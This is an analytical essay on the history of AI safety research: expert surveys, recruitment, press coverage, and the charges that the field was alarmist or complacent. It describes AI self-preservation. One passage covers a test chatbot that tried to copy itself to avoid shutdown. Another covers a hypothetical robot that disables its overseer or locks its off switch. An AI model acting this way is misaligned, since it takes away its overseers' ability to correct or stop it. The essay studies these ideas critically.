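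| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is at least moderately important | 70% | 82% |
| It is less valuable to work on today than other problems in AI | 63% | 40% |
| It is more valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% |
| It is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 69% |

In 2016, most researchers accepted that the problem was real but did not think it was a good use of their time. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) described the results more favorably. It reported "broad support" for the arguments of AI safety researchers and noted that a third of respondents considered the problem at least as valuable to work on as others. Nearly two thirds, however, considered it less valuable.

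Their reason was probably timing. When 74 researchers described what people most misunderstood about AI risk, the most common answer, from 13, was that at the current rate of progress general AI was further away than people thought. Only seven blamed the influence of fiction.

The survey closed on 28 June 2016, about a week after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, so it shows roughly what researchers thought before the best-known attempt to convince them that they could start work. By 2022 opinion had moved in the direction Amodei wanted, but researchers had also come to see the problem as harder, despite the reassuring headlines.

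The 2016 and 2022 surveys were six years apart, and language models spread through the field in that time. Most of the 2022 respondents were also different people, who had published papers in 2021. Neither survey can show whether the change in views came before or after 2020, or what caused it. A 2019 survey of 524 researchers suggests that some of it came early, since a strong majority already wanted safety research to have higher priority. However, its designers had changed many of the questions, so the comparison with 2016 is unreliable.

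Opinion changed little after 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI. Seventy percent wanted safety research to have higher priority, and respondents still did not generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems. All these surveys measured researchers' opinions, which don't show whether they worked on safety themselves.

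### Which texts they liked

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) is the closest thing to a test of whether researchers responded better to an engineering framing than to warnings. Gates and Burns picked authors at random from three 2021 machine-learning conferences, and 28 of them went through eight short introductions to AI safety, including some recorded talks. The participants rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

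Gates and Burns combined the three ratings and ranked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt first. A talk by Gates about what AI researchers think of the risks came next, followed by an essay by Sam Bowman on why researchers who work on language should engage with safety. Work by John Schulman and Russell followed, then work by Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. In their written comments, participants often complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence.

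"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had tried to answer almost exactly these complaints six years earlier. Steinhardt co-wrote that paper, but so did Schulman and Christiano, who ranked lower.

People who commented on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that participants may have liked Steinhardt's posts because they contain little to disagree with. The posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. Gates's talk came second even though it is about alignment and existential risk throughout, which suggests that researchers will tolerate the subject if the speaker addresses their objections.

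The study was a small pilot. Everyone received the texts in the same order and could see who had written them, so participants may have been rating the writers' reputations. They liked Steinhardt's text slightly more than Gates's (5.7 against 5.4), but a commenter calculated that the difference could easily have arisen by chance. Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind. The participants had published in 2021, when language models were already familiar, so their preferences are weak evidence of what would have attracted a student in 2016.

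Gates had separately interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI. Five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This result is closer to a measure of persuasion, although Gates did not interview a comparison group about another topic. It also suggests that a long conversation about the alignment problem itself could influence researchers who might have stopped reading an essay on it.

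### "That's cool"

David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2018 agenda on reward modelling and is now a professor at the University of Montreal, had been raising the subject at conferences for years. Writing in 2026, he recalled that many researchers were openly hostile at first. Russell's support helped less than Krueger had hoped, because the deep-learning researchers around him saw Russell as a representative of old-fashioned AI. Russell's reputation had impressed Open Philanthropy, but it evidently counted for less with these researchers, whom the field most needed to recruit.

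By 2016 researchers were more polite about AI safety, and Krueger gave some of the credit to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and that year's workshop. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and name their own specialty, such as computer vision. Krueger felt that they were treating him like a member of a cult. They accepted safety as one more research topic but showed no interest in working on it.

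Later, students wanted to work on alignment, but their professors told them it was a waste of time. Krueger had about half a dozen conversations about this at every AI conference he attended. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning, when students also took an interest before their professors did.

This is one committed person's account, and he may have remembered the rejections best. But other academics describe a similar attitude. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI systems, comparing the attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A student whose professor was discouraging had good reason to look at the internships and company teams outside the university.

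### How many people joined

Few researchers worked on AI safety before 2020. At the end of 2016, three of the best-known organisations, MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, had about a dozen safety researchers between them, though others worked at Oxford, Berkeley and elsewhere.

By 2022, according to a later estimate, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on related subjects such as policy. By September 2025 there were roughly 600 technical workers and 500 others. These figures came from listing organisations with the help of web searches and Google's Gemini, then guessing from their websites how many of their staff worked on safety.

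This method misses people who study safety at organisations whose descriptions don't use the word. A member of the Berkeley centre estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, but the list has 10. The list is even less reliable for the early years, because it applies one staff figure to an organisation's whole history. Its figure for DeepMind in 2016 is therefore 30 safety researchers, several times the number who worked there that year.

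Organisations founded after 2020 account for about three quarters of the technical workers on the 2025 list. Transformer also reports that applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Most of the growth therefore came after the period when Russell, Amodei and others made their case to the public.

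### Other reasons to join

Krueger attributes the late growth to language models. By about 2020, models like GPT-3 could do a great deal, but getting them to do it took skill. Alignment methods made this easier, so companies wanted them and researchers studied them. He thinks curiosity and fear of extinction contributed little to the growth. The common view became that there was obviously an alignment problem, but not an existential risk.

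This fits the dates better than any explanation based on talks and papers from 2016. But the most useful of these methods was human feedback, which Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues had developed as safety research. Because they treated safety as ordinary machine learning, they produced a method that companies later needed, and that demand attracted researchers. The engineering approach probably brought in far more people this way than by persuading them.

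Machine learning was also growing fast. Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 authors for the 2016 survey. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences, after setting some aside for another survey. The pool of possible recruits had therefore grown by a factor of at least 2.6 in six years. If a hypothetical 1% of each group had gone into safety, the number of recruits would have risen from 16 to 43, even though the share recruited stayed the same.

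Many people who joined early had other motives. According to Transformer, several of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with leading them into the field. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a wider audience. These works persuaded people that the danger was enormous, which did not require showing that the problem could be solved.

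Effective altruism then gave such people a community to join. Researchers who have studied AI safety as a culture describe a community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, shared research and prize competitions. Their typical recruit is a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides on a career reducing the risks from AI. The student worries about AI first and looks for a technical problem afterwards. Much of the researchers' evidence dates from after 2020, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly a large funder, but this order of events is plausible for earlier recruits too.

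The engineering framing mattered most to people who were already worried about AI and wanted a way to help. In 2014 a worried student could have read Bostrom and found no obvious way to help without joining a philosophy institute or learning mathematical logic. By 2017 the same student could study machine learning, join a company's safety team and keep the option of a well-paid job elsewhere. The framing probably affected the skills of recruits more than their number. The obvious way to check would be to ask a representative sample of the people who joined between 2015 and 2020 what brought them in, but nobody seems to have done this.

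Amodei told Wiblin that he had known about the AI safety community's work for some time before he wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but that nothing it described had seemed "actionable".

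## Why the field was called alarmist

By 2016 Russell, Amodei and their colleagues were describing AI risk in terms of wrong objectives, off switches and cleaning robots, yet critics still called the field alarmist. Many computer scientists blamed the press. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that several of them privately complain of relentlessly negative coverage and an obsession with "killer robots". But researchers who measured the coverage mostly found it positive.

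### What the newspapers printed

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. They extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to rate how optimistic or pessimistic each one was about the future of AI and mark which hopes and fears it expressed. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

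The share of AI articles that mentioned people losing control of the machines more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, but it started very low. The readers who labeled the articles found only 231 mentions in thirty years, and even that count is on the high side because one reader's vote was enough to include a mention. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it included did not express the concern. Requiring two votes removed these errors but missed 41% of the real cases. A program trained on the readers' labels found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015.

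In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) studied a random sample of 399 articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Trained students coded each article. Of the articles, 52.9% discussed at least one benefit of AI and 47.6% discussed at least one risk. Business was the main topic of about a third, and some kind of threat from AI was the main topic of 34, or 9%.

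The students also rated how specifically each article described a risk. Articles were fairly specific about misuse, lost jobs and privacy, but vague about runaway machines and threats to human existence. The engineering framing consisted largely of specific examples, such as a robot with the wrong reward. These newspapers seldom included such examples, so their readers learned that some people feared for humanity but not why.

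British coverage was even more commercial. According to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of the AI articles in six news outlets over eight months were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, though 12% mentioned Elon Musk.

Other studies differ on the trend. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites one that found no negative bias in *The New York Times* between 1956 and 2018, and another that found coverage in both specialised and established media grew gradually more negative during the 2010s. None of these studies supports the complaint that killer robots dominated the news.

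### Why a calm message could sound alarming

The people who got the most attention were not AI researchers. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) followed the public warnings of prestigious scientists and entrepreneurs from 2014 to 2018. Galanos called them "expanding experts" because they were speaking outside the fields that had made them famous, traced how their statements affected policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States, and found AI experts largely absent from the debate.

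AI experts had taken part, but reporters often overlooked them. In the blog post *Review of "Artificial Intelligence*, Korbonits (2015) complained that articles about Hawking's and Musk's fears kept citing the open letter of January 2015 as a primary source. Korbonits considered the letter "neither alarmist nor reactionary" and pointed out that LeCun, Hinton and Bengio had also signed it. The famous signatures helped the letter reach the public but also tied it to what Hawking and Musk had said the year before.

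Readers also already had ideas about AI. Obozintsev, in a master's thesis on how the media frame AI, found that killer robots and threatening computers from films and television gave people a foundation for understanding the subject. Someone whose idea of AI comes from *The Terminator* may well conclude that Google expects to need an off switch when they read that it is working on one.

The charge of alarmism was not entirely wrong. To present alignment as a solvable engineering problem, researchers had to say that the danger was real. For people who had never worried about AI, an article about making it safe could be the first they heard of the risk.

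### What Americans expected

In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Their results, published in 2019, suggest the warnings had not caused a panic. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* reports that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% thought AI or robots should be carefully managed. The centre was part of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, so it was not neutral, but the polling company YouGov ran the survey and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance.

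People were gloomier about "high-level machine intelligence", defined in the survey as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The chapter *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 34% expected such machines to harm humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. About a quarter expected them to do good. The median respondent saw a 54% chance that they would arrive by 2028.

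Yet the chapter *General attitudes toward AI* reports that respondents rated AI among the less likely and less damaging of fifteen global risks over the next ten years. Zhang and Dafoe thought that Americans might not see AI as a serious global risk, or might expect the damage to come some time after advanced AI is developed.

In an experiment within the survey, some respondents read a message about AI's threat to humanity before answering questions about military spending on AI and cooperation with China. Their answers did not differ detectably from those of respondents who hadn't read it. A short message is likely to have less effect than years of headlines, and the questions covered only two policies, but the result does not support the fear that talk of extinction would panic the public.

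### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave sceptics their best-known line. In *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview published by Splinter, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in hundreds of years a colonised Mars might be crowded and polluted, and somebody might ask how he could not care about everyone dying there. His answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

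Ng's objection was about tractability. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to do anything useful about it. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had read far more parallel Chinese and English text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. In the meantime, he was more worried about jobs. He used the Mars comparison again at a conference in March 2016, and Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he again conceded such robots might be possible some day.

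Ng's objection was serious, and it had troubled Karnofsky, who worried that transformative AI might have nothing in common with the methods of 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared three months after Ng's conference talk and answered him fairly directly by proposing experiments that researchers could run on existing systems. But Ng also spoke of software turning "evil", which Russell and Bostrom had never predicted.

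Other critics objected to the tone. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave a Luddite Award each year for the worst anti-technology idea. In January 2016 it announced that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had beaten nine other nominees with 27% of the public vote (ITIF 2016). Its president, Robert Atkinson, argued that doomsday scenarios scared policymakers and the public, eroding support for research that could raise productivity and wages.

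Atkinson did not think that Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite. He praised Musk for investing in AI, "including research to ensure that AI is safe", but said that comments about summoning the demon undid the good. The award targeted alarming language, which ITIF said had stirred "fear and hysteria" in 2015, not research on making AI safe. Atkinson's worry that such warnings would reduce investment was reasonable, and Karnofsky had a similar worry about premature regulation. But ITIF offered no evidence that investment had fallen as a result, and a few months later Amodei's colleagues at Google and OpenAI were publishing safety research as part of their ordinary work.

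A simpler complaint concerned credentials. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted Oren Etzioni as saying that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied by listing prominent AI researchers who had raised the same concerns. Because each side could name distinguished people, Etzioni conducted a poll.

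### A poll about dates

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent Etzioni's question to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives to researchers with long records of important work. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
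|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September. The headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future, so he counted more than nine in ten of the fellows as seeing no foreseeable threat. The survey was the best evidence the sceptics had, because its response rate was a respectable 41% and the fellows were the kind of expert missing from the news.

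In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied that Etzioni's poll hadn't asked about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe wrote that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable, and that by his logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom, too, thought that surveys of experts gave too little weight to late dates. His and Russell's arguments depended on how much harm a machine could do if it was more intelligent than the people who had set its objective, and on how long it would take to learn to set objectives properly, rather than on superintelligence being close.

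They also compared the poll with one Bostrom had used, which did ask about harm. More than half of the top AI researchers who answered it saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse. That question is more relevant, but only 29 of the hundred most-cited researchers replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

Dafoe and Russell were right that predicting when superintelligence will arrive is different from estimating how dangerous it will be, but the date is relevant to Ng's objection. If superintelligence is 60 years away, more of today's work is likely to be wasted than if it is 15 years away, so a researcher could accept everything in Bostrom's book and still prefer to wait. In a response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented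 Bostrom's work, but said he still disagreed on many of the details.

### Sceptics who trusted the engineers

Some sceptics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, accepted that AI safety was an engineering problem and concluded that nobody needed to worry about it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes his 2015 argument that people who feared AI were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines, when "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This distinction between intelligence and goals is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom concluded that an intelligent machine might pursue a terrible goal and Pinker concluded that it had no reason to want power, but neither conclusion follows without knowing what goal people will give the machine.

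Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* presented Pinker's case against what he called the Robopocalypse. In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that engineers develop AI gradually and test it like any other technology. He supported this with Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about bridges that stay up. Russell had used the comparison to tell AI researchers that safety was their job, but Pinker used it to tell the public that they were already doing it.

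In *Apocalypse AI*, Shermer (2017) also argued that every prediction of the apocalypse had failed and that AI was developing slowly, so "we have plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems". However, no correct prediction of human extinction could appear in that record, because nobody would be left to record it. Etzioni later argued that developments such as fully self-driving cars would give warning of human-level AI, leaving ample time to design off switches.

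In September 2019 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution, which machines never went through. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the online argument that followed. Instrumental convergence is the usual name for Omohundro's idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself.

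Russell returned to his coffee-fetching robot, this time giving it a button that disables the person who might switch it off. He wrote that the robot would press the button however small the risk of being switched off, without any hatred or survival instinct. Zador replied that attacking people is risky for the robot because they fight back. LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard. He compared Russell's argument to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, when no one would build a car without brakes.

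Some made-up numbers show where they disagreed. Coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off first. Zador's version adds a 5% chance that an attack fails and the robot gets nothing. LeCun's version adds a penalty of 1,000 for harming anyone.

| The robot's choice | Russell's version | Zador's version | LeCun's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
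| Disable the person | 1 | 0.95 | −999 |
| Lock the off switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both objections count against the attack, but the robot still does best by keeping everyone away from its switch. Zador himself suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could put a force field around it. Russell replied that this was one of the things researchers were trying to avoid. A designer could also penalise locking the switch, but would then have to anticipate the robot's next way around the penalty. LeCun answered that designers should be able to add new terms to the objective whenever the machine misbehaved. That works as long as the machine lets them, and the off-switch game was meant to study whether it would.

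They also argued about a real case, social media that maximises clicks. Russell cited it as an example of companies putting wrong objectives into machines "all the time". LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because clever people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. It also supports LeCun's point, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective. But Facebook's algorithm had no means of resisting the change, so the example cannot show what would happen with a machine that could resist.

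Yoshua Bengio, trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. If so, they disagreed more about acceptable risk than about engineering. A 0.1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) later stated the principle on Russell's side, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Aviation engineers already work this way, so the appeal to ordinary engineering does not show that LeCun was right.

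LeCun, Bengio and Russell all accepted that there was a technical problem to work on. LeCun agreed that designing good objectives was hard, and Bengio liked Russell's idea of machines that stay uncertain about their objectives. But LeCun also said they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had a visible path to truly autonomous machines. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with that line. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, written later by someone who often sided with Russell and Bengio, judged that the exchange had not significantly changed anyone's mind.

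### Distant danger and present harm

Other critics thought the warnings distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, argued in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, who could overlook biased algorithms without being harmed by them. According to *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), such criticism has appeared particularly in the popular media, from scholars like the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. *Scientific American*'s *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics think speculation crowds out discussion, research and regulation of discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

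The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) feared that the warnings would slow AI development, while other critics worried that they would let companies avoid responsibility for the harm their systems caused. Presenting alignment as an engineering problem did little to address the second concern, since an off switch would not help an applicant whom a hiring program had wrongly rejected.

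Some evidence suggests that the warnings attracted governments' attention. Galanos found traces of them in policy documents, and in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Officials have limited attention, so the warnings may have drawn some of it away from other problems, though neither case shows which ones.

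The evidence on newspapers and the public suggests the opposite. In the sample that Chuan and colleagues studied, the share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018, the same year that coverage of threats from AI peaked. After four years of warnings from famous people, Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's survey still considered problems they could already see the most pressing of thirteen challenges: surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy.

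Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge directly in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. The experiments are good, but they don't test whether existential risk competes with immediate harms for legislators' limited time. A legislator who spends an afternoon on a hearing about extinction cannot use that afternoon for one on hiring software.

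Public opinion also counted against Crawford's point about men. Zhang and Dafoe found that 39% of men but 25% of women supported developing high-level machine intelligence, and they noted that this conflicted with the claim that the people worried about advanced AI are mainly men. However, people can oppose a technology without fearing extinction, and Crawford was writing about the people who led the debate.

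The claim about money is harder to test. Open Philanthropy funded much of the early research, and it chose AI because of the possible scale of a disaster. Without that argument, it would probably have spent the money on one of its other causes, not on research into biased algorithms. The effect on universities and companies may have been different, because a professor who hires a student to work on reward hacking has one fewer place for a student who studies discrimination. Nobody seems to have measured this.

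### The charge in 2026

Critics can no longer say that the people raising the alarm are outsiders. Geoffrey Hinton, whose signature on the 2015 letter was supposed to show that it was moderate, is now one of the most prominent people raising it. In AI Impacts' survey of late 2023, half of the researchers gave at least a 5% probability to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that had sent out Etzioni's poll, objected in Scientific American that asking the question this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. He may be right about the wording, but the same objection would apply to almost any survey on the subject.

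According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, a significantly larger share of AI coverage framed the technology in terms of danger and risk after November 2022. Total coverage also grew enormously, so a casual reader became far more likely to see this framing.

Critics now often challenge how researchers describe their experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examined Hinton's story about a chatbot that tried to copy itself to another server to avoid being shut down. He concluded, "They want to survive like we do." The magazine found that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They had then given it a company email explaining that its replacement would drop this goal and how the chatbot might copy itself.

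This criticism of Hinton's wording is fair, because a machine can follow such heavy hints without wanting anything. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI, cites a related warning from Johnson and Verdicchio that those debating risk can mistake the choices of the people behind a system for the machine's autonomy. But when the magazine asked Hinton whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he pointed to instrumental convergence, which doesn't require one. The test shows that a chatbot can try to avoid being shut down when researchers supply the goal and the means, but not how often one would do so without their help.

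## Why the field was called complacent

Some of the people who most feared superintelligence thought AI safety researchers were complacent, even though sceptics called the same researchers alarmist. These critics agreed that alignment was a technical problem, but they thought that comparing it to ordinary engineering wrongly suggested it could be solved by building a machine, watching it fail and building a better one.

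### Rockets and strawberries

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this case in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford about seven weeks before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. Yudkowsky (2016) asked his audience whether they could get an arbitrarily powerful machine to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate" if they could formally specify its preferences. Designers in this scenario can do more than Russell hoped to achieve, since they can give the machine any goal they are able to write down. The task is still hard, partly because the machine can always use more resources to check its work, as it could if its goal were to make exactly one million paperclips.

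Yudkowsky also compared alignment to engineering, but he chose unforgiving kinds. He argued that rockets are hard because their parts are under extreme stress, and that an algorithm that worked in a staggering robot may break in new ways when it runs at a smarter-than-human level. Space probes are hard because nobody can reach them for repairs after launch. Cryptography is hard because clever attackers look for flaws, and a machine searching for ways to reach its goal may find flaws too.

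Like Russell and Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that work on alignment could begin. MIRI's abridged transcript of his talk, *AI Alignment*, is subtitled "Why It's Hard, and Where to Start". He disagreed with them about how much researchers could learn from systems too weak to do serious damage.

By 2022 Yudkowsky had almost given up. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that none of the difficulties seemed impossible to him for human science to overcome, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But people would have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they ran a system capable of killing them all. For decades, researchers had built neural networks with sigmoids, complicated functions that pass learning signals poorly through many layers, before they discovered and adopted max(x, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and works much better. Yudkowsky expected people to make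 the first critical try with methods that were flawed like sigmoids, before they had found the simpler ones that work better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put the argument to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. In an online supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they pointed out that early submarines often flooded, crashed or exploded, and that engineers learned to build safe ones partly from these disasters. They considered alignment an immature field, like alchemy, that could not safely mature through such disasters. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that people can't hand the problem to AI systems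 either, because people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

This argument directly attacks Amodei's feedback loop, in which researchers guess, test and correct themselves. It assumes that there will be a fairly sharp boundary beyond which people can't correct a failure, and that lessons from weaker systems won't carry across it. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considered its case unproven. Christiano has objected to comparing AI training with natural selection, which favoured people who had children but produced a species that invented contraception. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers choose what to select for. He expects that humans carefully bred for friendliness would stay friendly until their abilities were far beyond those of people today. He offered this conclusion tentatively,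 and it still leaves a point at which the method might fail.

### Three charges of complacency

People who call the field complacent may be making any of three charges, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Researchers misled the public. This needs evidence that people came away less worried than the researchers themselves were, because of what researchers told them or left out.
- Researchers misled themselves. This needs evidence that they accepted arguments because they liked the conclusions, for example by keeping a conclusion after the argument for it had failed.
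- Their work sped up AI. This needs an estimate of when the same advances would have come without them.

Misleading the public and bringing dangerous AI closer are separate harms, and a researcher could do either one without the other.

### A version without extinction

David Krueger, who worked on the 2018 reward modelling agenda, recalled in 2026 that AI safety had entered mainstream AI research in a "sanitized" version that left out existential risk. He wrote that even after language models made alignment popular, researchers who feared extinction would hint at it and watch how their colleagues reacted. He believes this slowed acceptance of the danger. He also described a "ditch of danger", in which people have solved alignment well enough to make AI very useful but not to make it safe.

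Krueger's account fits what he and Critch had noted in 2020, that no research agenda discussed extinction at length. But he was describing what researchers told one another. The clearest evidence about what they told the public comes from someone who began working in communications and policy at DeepMind in 2018 and described the job in a comment on *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history of the field. By this account, if a journalist asked a DeepMind researcher about existential risk, the researcher was supposed to call such talk alarmism from science fiction and say that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design". The conversation would then move on to health or the climate.

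That script offered only reassurance, with no mention of a hard problem that researchers could begin working on. It also conflicted with the reward modelling agenda, in which DeepMind's own researchers wrote that success was not guaranteed. According to the former employee, middle managers rather than senior leaders resisted discussing risk, and changing the policy took months of internal argument. This is one person's memory of one company, but it concerns instructions that the person had to work with.

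Evidence that the public became calmer is harder to find. In the 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, more Americans expected harm than good from high-level machine intelligence, so any reassurance had limited effect, though people might have been even more worried if researchers had spoken more freely. Testing this would require comparing people who had heard the researchers' reassuring account with similar people who hadn't.

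### Arguments that suited the people making them

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind's safety team in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, blames himself along with his colleagues. He describes their plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities, or what AI systems can do. Ngo thinks this plan was too flexible, because a researcher could defend almost any project by claiming that things would have gone worse if somebody else had done it, and nobody could test that claim.

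Ngo's main example is the "overhang", a large stock of computer chips that nobody is using to full effect. A new discovery could put them all to work and make AI much more powerful almost overnight. Some researchers argued that it was safer to make progress early, while there were fewer chips, so that later progress would be slower. Ngo noticed that people applied this reasoning to whichever part of AI they were already working on, and assumed that some other shortage would slow things down later.

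Ngo remembers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of chips. He now thinks he had been "flinching away" from the possibility that Altman's reasons weren't sincere. He also found that he had voted down an earlier post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. These admissions are good evidence about Ngo, but they don't establish what his colleagues were thinking.

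The engineering approach gave researchers a reason to build stronger systems. Amodei's feedback loop needs a real system to test, and the systems of 2017 could not hold a conversation. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whom Ngo quotes, Amodei said in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values with people. He later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 processors. Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for studying alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing the assistant so that it would have something to align.

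Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, replied that he would have made most of the choices Ngo criticised. He thought researchers had to try simple methods before complicated ones, or they would never know whether the complications helped. He compared some alignment work to that of an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps the army fight. Ngo liked the comparison but thought it counted against the work. He argued that if people who hoped to prevent a war ended up improving its weapons, they should ask how that had happened.

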